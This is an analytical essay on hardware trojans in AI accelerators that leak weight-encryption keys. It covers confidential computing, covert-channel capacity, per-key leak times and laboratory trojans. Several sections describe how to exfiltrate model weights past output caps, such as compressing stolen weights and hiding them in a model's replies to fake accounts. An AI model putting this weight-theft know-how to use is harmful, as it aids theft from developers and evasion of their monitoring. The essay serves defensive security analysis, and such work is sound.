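# Hardware trojans that leak weight-encryption keys instead of model weights

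## Weight encryption and hardware trojans

A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a chip during its design, fabrication or packaging. One possible target is the AI accelerator, the specialised processor (usually a graphics processing unit, or GPU) on which companies train and run AI models. A stolen copy of a leading model would be worth a great deal to a rival company or a hostile state. Defenders have taken some comfort from the size of leading models, which fill terabytes, because a circuit that has to stay hidden can send data only very slowly. Size may offer less protection when the owner keeps the model encrypted, because a trojan could leak the decryption key, which is only a few hundred bits long.

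### What weights are and why a chip must read them

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training starts with arbitrary values and repeatedly adjusts them using a very large body of text or other data. A thief wants the file of final values. The largest models have between several hundred billion and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

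In a report on weight security, RAND (2024), an American policy research institute, explained that model weights are an attractive target because running a model costs far less than training it. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated that running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Besides the weights and computing power, a thief would need only the network's architecture, meaning its layout, which RAND thought the structure of the weights might reveal.

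To run a model, an accelerator multiplies numbers derived from the input by the model's weights, and the circuits that do this normally need the unencrypted values of both. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on numbers that stay encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for models of this size and speed. The weights therefore have to exist in readable form in the accelerator's memory and compute cores while the model runs.

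### Encryption, and the keys behind it

Model weights, like other data, can be at rest (on a disk), in transit (on a network or a cable between chips) or in use (inside a processor that is working on them). Encryption has long covered the first two states. Data in use remained exposed until recently, according to the GPU maker NVIDIA's introduction to its own remedy, confidential computing. This is hardware isolation meant to hide data in use from the machine's operator, and the isolated region is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes the usual mechanism, in which an engine on the chip encrypts data before writing it to memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it.

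The term "encryption in use" is slightly misleading, because the processor still computes on unencrypted numbers. The trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates those numbers from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. The chip itself enforces this isolation, so a trojan in the chip would already be inside the protected boundary.

Symmetric encryption protects the weights file, so the same key encrypts and decrypts it. The standard cipher is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, whose longest key has 256 bits. There are 2^256 such keys, roughly 10^77, which is too many for anyone to try. Only the key is secret, since the algorithm is public.

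The widely used counter modes of AES can protect a huge file with a small key. The cipher combines the key with a running counter to produce a long stream of bits that looks random. The computer merges this stream with the file bit by bit, and merging the same stream a second time restores the original. The stream is as long as the file, so a spy smuggling it out would have to move terabytes, as much data as the weights themselves. But anyone who has the key can regenerate the whole stream. The only other input is the counter's starting value, which is not secret and is normally stored next to the file.

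Owners usually use more than one key to protect stored weights. In envelope encryption, a storage key encrypts and decrypts the weights, and a second key encrypts the storage key. The owner can keep the encrypted, or "wrapped", storage key beside the weight file. The second key stays in a key server, a separate machine or cloud service that unwraps storage keys on request but never releases the second key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic favor this arrangement because an attacker then needs permission on the key server rather than knowledge of a key.

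Envelope encryption protects the second key very well. It cannot protect the storage key to the same degree, because that key must be readable wherever the weights are decrypted.

### One model file, from storage to accelerator

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, part of a reference architecture that NVIDIA last updated in June 2026, describes how a developer can run its model on a customer's machines without letting the customer see the weights. The developer encrypts the weights, gives the key to a key server with a policy on when to release it, and ships the encrypted copy. Because this copy is unreadable without the key, Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept a lower level of security for the place where it is stored, such as cloud storage, than for the place where it is decrypted.

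The customer's staff start a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that encloses a whole virtual computer on the server's main processor (the CPU), with a GPU attached. To get the key, this machine must first pass attestation, in which a device proves through a signed report what it is and what firmware and software it runs. In NVIDIA's flow, a verifier first sends a fresh random number to prevent replay of old reports. Software in the virtual machine then collects evidence from the CPU, the GPU and its own startup image, all tied to that number, and the verifier compares the evidence with the values it expects. It can refuse because of unfamiliar firmware or a disabled security feature alone.

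Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how the key is then released. The attestation report contains a short-lived public key, and only the TEE has the private half. After the key server checks the report, it unwraps the storage key, encrypts it with that public key and sends it back. The untrusted host relays these messages but cannot recover the storage key from them.

The file can then reach the accelerator in two ways. In the end-to-end design, only the accelerator can obtain the storage key, and the rest of the server passes along data it cannot read. The other design uses two TEEs. The CPU's TEE receives the storage key, decrypts the weights, and re-encrypts them under a temporary session key that it shares with the accelerator. The accelerator decrypts this version and never receives the storage key.

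NVIDIA's flow follows the second route, since it releases the model key into the confidential virtual machine. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) aim for the end-to-end route in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for AI developers who expect the most capable states to target their models. SL5 is the highest of five security levels that RAND defined in its 2024 report. In their design, accelerators would receive data encrypted at its origin, decrypt it only on the chip, and keep the keys in a secure element that the host cannot read. What a trojan could steal depends heavily on which of these designs the owner picks.

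### Trojans and covert channels

Engineers describe a hardware trojan by its trigger and its payload. The trigger is the condition that activates it, such as a rare bit pattern or a counter reaching a certain value, though some trojans are always on. The payload is what the trojan does once active, such as corrupting a result, disabling a function or leaking a secret.

HAMLOCK, a trojan design for neural-network chips, shows how small a trojan's trigger and payload can be. According to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, the trigger checks a few bits and the payload adds a fixed number to a value. The added logic took up at most around a tenth of a percent of the chip's area on an older 45-nanometre process. Power consumption rose by a few percent in the worst of the three designs, and in the other two a tester comparing the chip with a clean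 one couldn't distinguish the difference from noise. HAMLOCK tampers with a network's behaviour but leaks nothing, and the figures come from design tools, so it is mainly evidence of how little space a trojan needs.

An attacker can insert a trojan during design, fabrication or packaging. During design, a chip passes through many people and software tools, and it usually contains blocks bought from other firms. A change at this stage goes into every copy. During fabrication, the factory works from the finished layout and could alter it. Packaging is also exposed because a modern accelerator combines several pieces of silicon and stacks of memory in one unit. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025), who surveyed the security of machine-learning hardware, treat insertion during design and manufacturing as a separate threat from attacks on a chip that left the factory clean. Thiergart and colleagues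 say that someone who can modify the chip during manufacturing can bypass every other protection in their standard.

Attestation probably doesn't help against a trojan that leaks the key. It shows that a chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, and both may well be true of a chip with a trojan added at the factory. The key server would then release the key to it.

A leaking trojan also needs a way to send the key out. It can use a covert channel, which is a hidden way of sending data through something not meant to carry it. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists many candidates in a data centre, including radio emissions from memory chips, fluctuations in the power a processor draws, and vibrations in racks or cooling water. A channel's maximum data rate depends on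 the range of frequencies it can use and the strength of its signal relative to the noise. A sender that accepts a very low rate can keep the signal well below the noise, where a monitor has trouble detecting it.

A side channel leaks secrets by accident, because a chip's power draw or radio emissions happen to depend on the data it handles. An attacker can work out the secrets by measuring these signals, without altering anything. A trojan's covert channel is a leak that the attacker arranged in advance. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes side channels and physical attacks from what the company's confidential computing protects against, and does not list chips altered during manufacture among the exclusions.

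### The argument in three premises

Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich call model weights "uniquely defensible assets" in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2025). People can memorise an idea or an algorithm and pass it on in conversation, but they can't do that with terabytes of weights, which are also hard to move covertly. RAND made the same point a year earlier, adding that a model's architecture is much harder to protect because it is small enough for an engineer to memorise.

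A storage key is far smaller than an architecture. Once the owner has encrypted the weights, a trojan might therefore be enough to steal them under three conditions:

1. The attacker can take the encrypted copy by ordinary means, such as a network intrusion or a corrupt insider.
2. The chip with the trojan handles a key that opens that copy.
3. The trojan can send a few hundred bits to someone who is able to receive them.

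The argument requires all three conditions. If they hold, the thief can decrypt the copy at leisure on other machines, and the trojan never has to send any weights.

The first premise is most plausible where the owner has relied on encryption and relaxed other protections. In the customer deployment above, no theft is necessary, because the encrypted copy is on the customer's own disks. The premise is much less plausible inside the enclaves that Thiergart and colleagues propose, where hardware limits how much data can leave in a given time. An encrypted copy is as large as the original, so the limit slows its theft just as much. But the attacker can store a copy taken today until the key leaks, and the old key will still decrypt that copy even if the owner later re-encrypts the weights under a new one.

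Whether premise 2 holds depends on which chip contains the trojan and which key that chip handles. If the CPU does the first decryption, a trojan in the accelerator can reach only the session key, which can decrypt recorded traffic between the two chips but not the stolen file. The attacker would then need either a tap on that link or a trojan in the CPU. On the end-to-end route, the storage key does reach the accelerator. For its two highest security levels, RAND calls for a weight-encryption key that is generated and stored inside the TEE, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic note. This is sound advice against software intruders, but it also makes the chip the only place where the key can be found, which makes a trojan there more valuable to an attacker.

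On the third premise, a few hundred bits is very little data to leak, but someone has to receive it, inside a guarded building or at the far end of a link that the defenders may be monitoring.

An attacker with an easier way to get the key has no use for a trojan. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an intruder with a stolen administrator account on a cloud service could find the encrypted weights, edit one policy on the key server and have it decrypt them. Altering a chip during manufacture is slow and expensive by comparison, so it makes sense mainly against owners who have closed off such shortcuts. Thiergart and colleagues plan for attackers who might attempt this, with budgets of up to $1 billion and years to spend.

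Nobody seems to have published these three premises as a single argument about AI accelerators, though parts of it appear in separate works. Besides the point about size, the IAPS executive summary warns that attackers can infer encryption keys from hardware emissions, that current AI chips are probably poorly defended against this, and that adversaries may plant backdoors in equipment before it is installed. The summary lists these as separate techniques and does not connect key theft with the defence that size provides. Thiergart and colleagues come closer, since they name cryptographic keys alongside weights as targets for theft and take manufacturing backdoors seriously. But their limit on outgoing data assumes that models are much larger than the permitted outputs, and a key is smaller than almost any output. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (2025) describes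 a trojan and a covert channel working together against an AI accelerator, but the accelerator is in a wireless device and the trojan leaks the weights rather than a key.

The gap is clearest in MIRI's survey, which accepts covert leakage of a few kilobits per second in exchange for cheap defences, partly because leaking even a mid-sized model at that rate would take more than three years. That is reasonable for verifying international agreements, the survey's subject, because the suspected cheat is the data centre's owner, who already has the keys. An owner trying to keep out a thief could not accept the same leakage, since a storage key would leak in under a second.

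## How much less a trojan must send if it leaks a key

The time needed to send data is its size in bits divided by the channel's rate. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) assumes that a leading model has 1.8 trillion parameters (weights) of 16 bits each, a guess at the size of a model like GPT-4. That comes to 2.88 × 10^13 bits, or 3.6 terabytes. A 256-bit storage key is about 1.1 × 10^11 times smaller.

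At one bit a second, a trojan could send the key in 256 seconds, a little over four minutes. Sending the weights would take about 910,000 years. Brown and colleagues assume that a thief could first compress the weights 32-fold, but sending them would still take about 28,500 years.

| Rate of the channel | 256-bit key | Weights, compressed 32-fold | Weights, full size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit/s | 4 minutes | 28,500 years | 910,000 years |
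| 1 kbit/s | a quarter of a second | 28.5 years | 910 years |
| 1 Mbit/s | under a millisecond | 10 days | 333 days |
| 10 Mbit/s | under a millisecond | 25 hours | 33 days |

A trojan could leak the key within a year by sending one bit every 34 hours. To leak the full weights in the same time, it would have to send about 900,000 bits per second. The wireless-device trojan in *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* leaks whole sets of weights, but trojans of that kind don't scale to terabytes.

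The assumed file size of 3.6 terabytes is realistic, though real files can be smaller. NVIDIA lists 1.6 trillion parameters for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released for anyone to download in April 2026. Lockwood reports in *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a page of technical notes, that the model stores the weights of its "experts" (the interchangeable sub-networks that make up most of the model) at only 4 bits each. Its file is therefore probably closer to 1 terabyte than 3.6, which is still about 30 billion times the size of the key.

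The size of the message also determines how faint the signal can be. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, a paper from the US Naval Research Laboratory, use Claude Shannon's formula for the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry data reliably:

C = W × log2(1 + P/N)

Here C is the rate in bits a second, W is the width of the frequency band, P is the power of the signal and N is the power of the noise. For a signal a thousand times weaker than the noise, in a band one kilohertz wide, the formula gives a maximum rate of about 1.4 bits a second, enough to send a key in three minutes. To send the full weights within a year at the same signal-to-noise ratio, a trojan would need a band about 630 megahertz wide.

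### Errors, repetition and short messages

The signal is so faint that the receiver will misread some of it, so the trojan has to send more than the key's 256 bits. Error-correcting codes add check bits, calculated from the message, that let the receiver fix some mistakes. Brown and colleagues use one to hide an ownership mark in a model's weights, and their code carries 447 bits of message in a block of 511. One such block has more than enough room for a key and would take eight and a half minutes to send at one bit a second, but the receiver could correct only a handful of errors in it.

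A noisier channel requires more transmitted bits. If the receiver misreads one bit in ten, the Shannon limit for a 256-bit key is about 480 transmitted bits. A crude scheme, in which the trojan sends every bit 15 times and the receiver takes the majority, needs 3,840 bits, or 64 minutes, and delivers the whole key correctly more than 99% of the time. If the receiver misreads four bits in ten, which is close to guessing, the theoretical minimum rises to about 8,800 bits, or two and a half hours. Short messages need somewhat more bits than these minimums, but even doubling or tripling the minimums changes little.

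At one bit a second, the trojan could also send the key about 10,000 times in a month, and the receiver could average the copies. A trojan that leaks weights can't do this, since each repetition would take another 910,000 years.

The thief also doesn't need a perfect copy of the key. A wrong key decrypts the file into gibberish, so the thief can test guesses. If up to five of the 256 bits are wrong and nobody knows which, there are about nine billion candidates, which an ordinary computer can try in minutes. If 40 bits in known positions are missing, there are about a trillion candidates, which might take a day. Guessing becomes infeasible well before half the key is missing, because nobody can try 2^128 keys.

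Bits per second is therefore a poor measure of the danger to a key. Moskowitz and Kang showed this with an artificial channel that takes one clock tick to send its first bit, two ticks for the next, then four, then eight, and so on. Because capacity is a long-run average, this channel's capacity is zero, yet it delivers a four-bit message perfectly in 15 ticks. They also imagined a channel that passes 100 bits in the first tick and only noise afterwards. Its capacity is also zero, even though it can leak an entire secret in that first tick.

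The "small message criterion", proposed as a supplement to capacity, states how long a message the defender will tolerate leaking, in how much time, and with what accuracy. For a storage key, the defender must prevent a leak of just 256 bits, even one with mediocre accuracy, for as long as a stolen copy encrypted under that key is worth reading. To make the leak take more than a year, the defender would have to keep the combined rate of all hidden channels below one bit every 34 hours.

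Moskowitz and Kang doubted that defenders could close such channels completely in practical systems, a view that DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, later called reasonable. In their database example, adding enough noise to slow a hidden channel also made honest users wait much longer for updates. Neither source discussed AI chips, but an accelerator has many power supplies, memory buses and network links that could carry hidden signals, so there is little reason to expect its channels to be easier to close.

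### Moving the encrypted copy

The thief still needs the encrypted weights. In one respect they are harder to steal than the unencrypted weights, because a thief cannot compress them much.

Compression programs rely on patterns, and good encryption leaves none to find. Klinc, Hazay and colleagues (2010), in *On Compression of Data Encrypted with Block Ciphers*, note that conventional methods therefore do badly on encrypted data. But Johnson, Wagner and Ramchandran (2004), in *On Compressing Encrypted Data without the Encryption Key*, showed that someone without the key can compress some encrypted data if the recipient has the key.

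In their example, the sender has a three-bit string, and the recipient already has another that differs from it in at most one position. The sender sorts the eight possible strings into four pairs of opposites, such as 000 and 111, and sends only the number of the pair that contains its string, which takes two bits instead of three. The recipient then picks the string in that pair that is closer to its own. In an encrypted file, the sender's string is a piece of the encrypted data, and the recipient can generate the other string from the key. The two are similar wherever the original data consists mostly of zeros. Klinc and colleagues extended the idea to AES in several common modes.

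A thief who expects to receive the key from a trojan would meet that condition, but the gain is limited. At best, these lossless methods shrink the encrypted file to the size that lossless compression would have achieved on the original. They were also designed for data with simple, known statistics. Trained weights have fairly random low-order bits, so a lossless method probably couldn't save much even on the unencrypted file.

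The large savings come from discarding precision, which requires reading the weights. Brown and colleagues split each layer's weights into small groups, sorted similar groups into clusters, and replaced each group with a reference to a typical member of its cluster. They repeated the process on the remaining error up to four times. After the theft, the attacker rebuilds approximate weights and repairs them with further training. Commercial compression avoids this training because its users want a model that runs immediately, but a thief can accept the delay.

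Brown and colleagues' best-supported result is for Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. They reduced it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, which they call 16-fold compression, though it is nearer 14-fold. They then trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the model's original training data, to repair the damage. It scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, against 56.5% for the original. A network with random weights and the same repair training scored 25.6%, about what guessing would produce, so the compressed weights had preserved real knowledge. The exam score understates the damage, because the model's average error (log loss) in predicting ordinary text rose from 3.28 to 3.69.

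Evidence for larger savings is weaker:

- **Seven billion parameters.** Qwen2-7B fell from 70.5% to 48.5% on MMLU at about 10-fold compression, and to 65.5% at about 5-fold. Brown and colleagues gave it only a twentieth of the repair training, so its size may not be to blame.
- **Thirty-two-fold.** They use this figure to estimate how long a theft would take. The nearest test was about 28-fold on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 48.4%.
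- **A hundred and sixty-fold.** This estimate for Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, rests on how closely the rebuilt weights matched the originals. They did not run the compressed model on any exam.

The study also found that, within one family of models, the weights of larger models lost less accuracy at the same compression. This gives some reason to expect that a trillion-parameter model would compress well, but the study did not compress one.

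Suppose a defender caps all outgoing traffic at 10 Mbit/s. Sending the encrypted copy takes 33 days, while sending the unencrypted weights takes 25 hours if they are compressed 32-fold. Sending them takes about two and a half days with the 14-fold compression that worked on the small model, and about six days with 5-fold compression. The difference is smaller for a model already stored at 4 bits per weight, because going from 4 bits to half a bit is only an 8-fold reduction.

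Whether the extra month matters depends on how tight the cap is and how likely the defender is to notice. Brown and colleagues describe an attacker who hides the stolen weights in a model's ordinary replies to fake customer accounts. They calculate the time in days as

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the data that each account receives in a day, N is the number of fake accounts, and s is the share of each reply that can carry hidden data. For a text-only service they allow up to 200,000 accounts, ten pages a day for each, and a tenth of each reply for hidden data. This works out at 4.8 billion bits a day, or about 56 kbit/s.

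The compressed weights would leave through that channel in 188 days. An encrypted copy would take 6,000 days, more than 16 years. If the defender has a 0.1% chance of catching the thief each day, as Brown and colleagues assume, the compressed weights get out 83% of the time and the encrypted copy about 0.2% of the time. Under the looser cap of 10 Mbit/s, with the same daily chance of detection, the encrypted copy gets out 97% of the time, so incompressibility protects the owner only if the cap is strict. The real chance of detection probably rises with the volume of suspicious traffic, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge they don't model.

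The key would fit into roughly fifty words of text at the same hiding rate, so no practical cap on outgoing data could stop a trojan from leaking it.

An attacker who already controls machines inside the protected network could avoid sending out the full-size encrypted copy. They could send the leaked key back in, decrypt the copy there, compress the weights and send those out. Klinc and colleagues mention the general possibility, since anyone with the key can decrypt, compress and encrypt again. This takes a lot of computing on machines that the defender may be watching, and at best it matches the 25 hours needed by a thief who had the unencrypted weights from the start. Behind the cap, a leaked key can therefore give an attacker access to the weights but can't get them out any faster than that. The key's small size helps the attacker where an encrypted copy is stored or sent outside the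 cap.

### Copies outside the cap

Encrypted copies of model weights are common, because one purpose of encryption is to make such copies acceptable. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting model weights to reduce the risk of unauthorized retrieval.

Backups are one source of the encrypted weights. Google Cloud breaks stored data into chunks, encrypts them, and replicates each one across its storage systems so that a failure cannot destroy the data. Any service that stores data reliably has to do something similar. Every replica gives a thief another place to steal the encrypted model, and the network around the accelerators doesn't control traffic leaving a backup site.

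Companies also run models in more than one place. Fierce Network reports that RAND identified at least five environments in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public services and installation on a customer's premises. Some weights also go to other companies, even under restrictive policies. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased and proprietary models outside OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

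Physical theft avoids the network. A 3.6-terabyte file fits on one ordinary drive. A corrupt technician could copy that drive, or a careless contractor could fail to destroy it. An attacker might also record encrypted traffic on a cable between two sites and wait for a trojan at one end to leak that session's key.

The published analyses that rely on weights being large leave out most of these cases. Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker isn't a physical insider and do not consider hardware security. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists the large size of weights as one of the defender's two main advantages, and excludes side channels and device theft. These limits are sensible for studying theft through a model's replies, but they exclude the conditions under which a leaked key is most useful to an attacker.

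### One key or thousands

So far we have assumed that one key decrypts the whole file. An owner could instead split the file into pieces and encrypt each under its own key, so that the trojan would have to leak every key. The advantage of leaking keys is then the size of one piece divided by 256 bits, or about 31 million to one for one-gigabyte pieces. The advantage would disappear only if each piece were as short as its 32-byte key, and the keys would then take up as much space as the weights.

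| Keys for a 3.6-terabyte model | Number of keys | Bits to leak | Time at 1 bit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for the whole file | 1 | 256 | 4 minutes |
| One per gigabyte | 3,600 | 921,600 | 11 days |
| One per megabyte | 3.6 million | 922 million | 29 years |
| Any number, all recoverable from one root secret | 1 root secret | 256 | 4 minutes |

Google Cloud already encrypts data in chunks of up to several gigabytes, each with its own data key. A model in four-gigabyte chunks would have 900 keys, which would take under three days to leak. Google Cloud presents the scheme as a way to limit the damage from one compromised key, and it does that well, but it wasn't designed to slow down a chip with access to every key. A delay of a few days is a small obstacle to a trojan that might operate for years.

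The last row of the table matters most in practice. Separate keys help only if they are independent, so that no single secret unlocks or generates them all. Google Cloud's Compute Engine, for instance, derives the keys for different parts of a disk snapshot from one master key for the group of snapshots. In Google Cloud's wider system, a central service called Keystore holds a smaller set of keys that wrap (encrypt) the data keys. A master key wraps those, and another master key wraps that one. Leaking a key near the top, together with the wrapped keys below it, would let an attacker decrypt a very large amount of data.

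A trojan in an accelerator would normally have no access to the top of such a hierarchy. Google Cloud keeps the highest key in the memory of a limited number of specially secured machines, with backups in physical safes, and does not let storage systems export the wrapping keys from Keystore. How much a trojan must leak depends on which secrets enter the altered chip. It must leak 3,600 keys if the accelerator receives 3,600 data keys one at a time, but only one if the accelerator receives a wrapping key and unwraps the data keys itself.

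Designers have a reason to choose the weaker arrangement, because it is faster. Google Cloud says that most of its storage systems add their own layers of wrapping keys to keep delays low. If a model were encrypted with a separate key for each megabyte, an accelerator would need 3.6 million keys every time it loaded the model, and asking a distant server to unwrap them all would be slow. A local wrapping key would remove that delay, but it would also bring the time needed for the leak back down to four minutes.

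If the keys are independent, the trojan also has to store them while it sends them. At one key per gigabyte, it would need to hold about 115 kilobytes for 11 days, and at one per megabyte, about 115 megabytes. A hidden circuit with that much memory would be far easier to find than one that holds a single 32-byte key. The trojan could avoid this by leaking a few keys each time the chip loads the model, but the theft would then take longer and the owner would have more chances to change the keys.

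Because a model this large runs across many accelerators, its owner could also limit a leak by giving each one only the keys to its own share of the weights. One altered chip would then expose only that share, which Brown and colleagues assume is worth far less than the whole model. This protects less against a trojan inserted at the design stage, because every chip of that type would contain it, but the thief would still have to collect signals from many chips.

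Providers don't always use separate keys, even when it would be easy. TechTalks' *The silent data leak hidden inside encrypted reasoning traces* (2026) describes how AI companies return a model's hidden reasoning to customers in encrypted form, so the customer's software can send it back with the next message. Researchers were able to decrypt these traces because the providers had used one static key across entire families of models. The traces aren't weights, but if a provider also encrypted all its weights with a single key, a trojan would need to send only 256 bits.

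The times in the table all assume a leak rate of one bit a second. At a thousand bits a second, leaking the megabyte keys would take 11 days instead of 29 years. The value of splitting the file therefore depends on how fast a trojan can leak without being noticed, and the best available evidence on that comes from laboratory trojans.

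## Laboratory trojans that leak keys or weights

Since 2009, researchers have built trojans that leak encryption keys, and more recently some that leak model weights. Some exist only in simulation, others run on FPGAs (chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure after manufacture), and a few were fabricated in silicon for the experiment. None of the experiments put a key-leaking trojan in a data-centre accelerator, so the evidence comes from much smaller chips with much less electrical noise.

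### Keys leaked through the power supply

Power draw is a well-known side channel, so chip designers build encryption circuits to leak as little as possible through it. Lin, Kasper and colleagues (2009), in *Trojan Side Channels*, assumed a chip that was well protected against this leak and added a small malicious circuit that restored it.

Lin and colleagues targeted the part of an AES circuit that expands the key into the values needed for each round of encryption. The circuit ran on an FPGA at 24 MHz. With 20,000 power traces (recordings of the chip's power draw), they could pick out part of the key, and in the abstract they reported a signal weaker than the chip's own noise. Reading the key from the signal also required a secret that only the trojan's designer had. A small version of the trojan had about 2^55 possible secrets and a larger one had 2^110, so a defender who found the signal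 might still be unable to read the key. Lin and colleagues left custom silicon, and an experimental test of how detectable the trojan was, for later work. Three of them also published *MOLES* (2009), which treats the same kind of leak as a threat from outside factories, since most chip companies no longer make their own chips.

Later trojans needed less added circuitry. In 2013 Becker and colleagues described one that changes only the dopants, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves. The altered transistors make the power draw of a protected AES circuit depend on the key. According to *CRESS* (2026), a study of how difficult such attacks are, the factory has to alter just one photomask, the stencil for one layer of the chip. The target was fairly weak, however, because attackers could already exploit leaks from that style of protected circuit without a trojan.

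Masking is a stronger protection, in which a circuit splits each secret value into random shares and never processes all of them together. In *The First Thorough Side-Channel Hardware Trojan*, Ender, Ghandali and colleagues (2017) described how to defeat masking without adding or removing any gates. Ghandali, Moos and colleagues (2019) then built such a trojan into two custom chips, one made in a 90-nanometre process and the other in a 65-nanometre process, and reported the work in *Side-Channel Hardware Trojan for Provably-Secure SCA-Protected Implementations*. Each chip contained a masked version of PRESENT, a compact cipher for small devices.

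The trojan stays dormant until someone runs the chip outside its specified operating conditions. Ghandali and colleagues found no reliable sign of leakage while it was dormant, in 50 million traces from the 90-nanometre chip or 80 million from the 65-nanometre one. After triggering it, they recovered four bits of the key, using 25 million traces from the first chip and 40 million from the second. The trojan added the equivalent of 18 gates to a cipher of about 5,000, or less than 0.4%.

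Ghandali and colleagues acknowledge that these chips were less stealthy than the concept behind them. They added delay gates, which the concept avoids, because they wanted a working prototype at the first attempt. The unaltered 65-nanometre cipher design could potentially have run at around 1 GHz. The trojan made it unreliable above 33 MHz, which a designer expecting anything like the original speed would have noticed.

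In *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, Perez and Pagliarini (2021) asked whether one rogue employee at a chip factory could insert a key-leaking trojan. They designed a 65-nanometre chip with four encryption cores, two for AES and two for PRESENT. Then, acting as the attacker, they modified the finished layout with the software that engineers ordinarily use for late corrections. This took 1 hour and 11 minutes, compared with more than five hours to lay out the original chip. The 71 minutes exclude the time an attacker would spend finding the key's location in the layout, which Perez and Pagliarini could not estimate.

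The factory returned 25 working samples, and the trojans worked in all of them. Each trojan varied its core's power draw in small steps that revealed the key two bits at a time. Perez and Pagliarini concluded that the attack extracts the key, though their bench test read only eight bits per core. The remaining bits would presumably leak the same way.

The laboratory conditions were very favourable for reading the signal. Only one core had power at a time, the clock ran only when needed, and the experimenters measured the result with an ammeter precise to picoamperes. In the smallest core, the trojan's signal was around 20 microwatts. An accelerator drawing 700 watts uses 35 million times as much power, and its consumption changes constantly with the workload. An attacker could build a stronger signal into a chip that large, but this experiment doesn't show how strong it would have to be.

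The trojans occupied otherwise empty space, so they did not make the chip larger. In design-tool estimates for eight versions of the cores, they raised the share of occupied space by one to three percentage points for AES and nine to fourteen for PRESENT. Total power rose by between 1% and 4% for AES and between 6% and 30% for PRESENT. The increases were larger for PRESENT because the cipher is tiny.

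Liu, Jin and Makris reported an earlier silicon demonstration, in a wireless encryption chip, in 2013. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to such trojans, but they use FPGAs or design files, or analyze earlier attacks.

### Weights leaked from small accelerators

*Hardware Trojans in eNVM Neuromorphic Devices* (Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues, 2023) presents a trojan that steals weights from an analog accelerator, which stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell and computes with currents. The trojan lets an attacker isolate one weight at a time, so that the chip's power draw reveals that weight's approximate value.

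Wu and colleagues simulated the attack on a network with 41,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits. They report recovering more than 90% of the weights across four memory technologies, although one gave only 64% until they simulated a finer converter between analog and digital signals. With a converter of modest precision, the copied network's accuracy was within 2.65 percentage points of the original's in the worst case. They capped the trojan's area at 0.5% of the chip. The attacker has to choose the network's inputs and record the chip's power use at a high rate, which in practice requires having the device.

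*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* describes a trojan that hides one byte of a model's weights in each Wi-Fi transmission for a second radio within range to collect. The trojan added about 1% to the radio's logic on an FPGA. At the signal strength the researchers chose, the intended receiver's error rate was the same as without the trojan.

They leaked four models, one of them in two versions, at a calculated rate of 3,105 bytes a second. The table's frontier model is the 1.8-trillion-weight model assumed earlier.

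| What leaks | Size | Time at 3,105 bytes/s | How many times larger the frontier model is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 32 bytes | 0.01 seconds | 110 billion |
| LeNet-5, a digit recogniser (8-bit version) | 61 KB | 20 seconds | 59 million |
| YOLO11n, an object detector | 10.5 MB | 56 minutes | 344,000 |
| Gesture-recognition network | 17 MB | 1 hour 31 minutes | 212,000 |
| MobileNetV3-Large, an image classifier | 21.9 MB | 1 hour 58 minutes | 164,000 |
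| Assumed frontier model | 3.6 TB | 37 years | 1 |

The experiment is less complete than the title suggests, because the FPGA board had no room for an AI accelerator and the researchers supplied the weights from outside. They argue that this makes no difference, since the trojan only has to read the weights from memory. That is reasonable for a chip that contains both an accelerator and a radio, but a data-centre accelerator has no Wi-Fi transmitter.

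Weights are hard to steal partly because of their size. A network's parameters can also leak unevenly from one layer to the next, according to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey of side-channel attacks by Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025). The Wi-Fi researchers mention that earlier work mostly used wireless channels like theirs to leak keys.

### Testing the finished chip

Manufacturers normally test a chip by feeding it inputs and checking its outputs. This can expose a trojan that corrupts results if the test happens to trigger it. A trojan that only leaks data leaves every output correct whatever the inputs, so Perez and Pagliarini consider any such test bound to fail.

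Measuring power is more promising. A tester can compare a suspect chip with a trusted one, but even clean chips differ. Among Perez and Pagliarini's 25 samples, the idle power of a given core typically varied by 8% to 15%. By their design estimates, the trojans added 0.4% and 4% to the idle power of the two AES cores, too little to distinguish from that variation. The slower PRESENT core gained 26%, which would probably be detectable.

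They also expect that specialised methods could detect their trojan, because it ran after every encryption and produced a regular fluctuation. An attacker could reduce that risk by activating the trojan less often.

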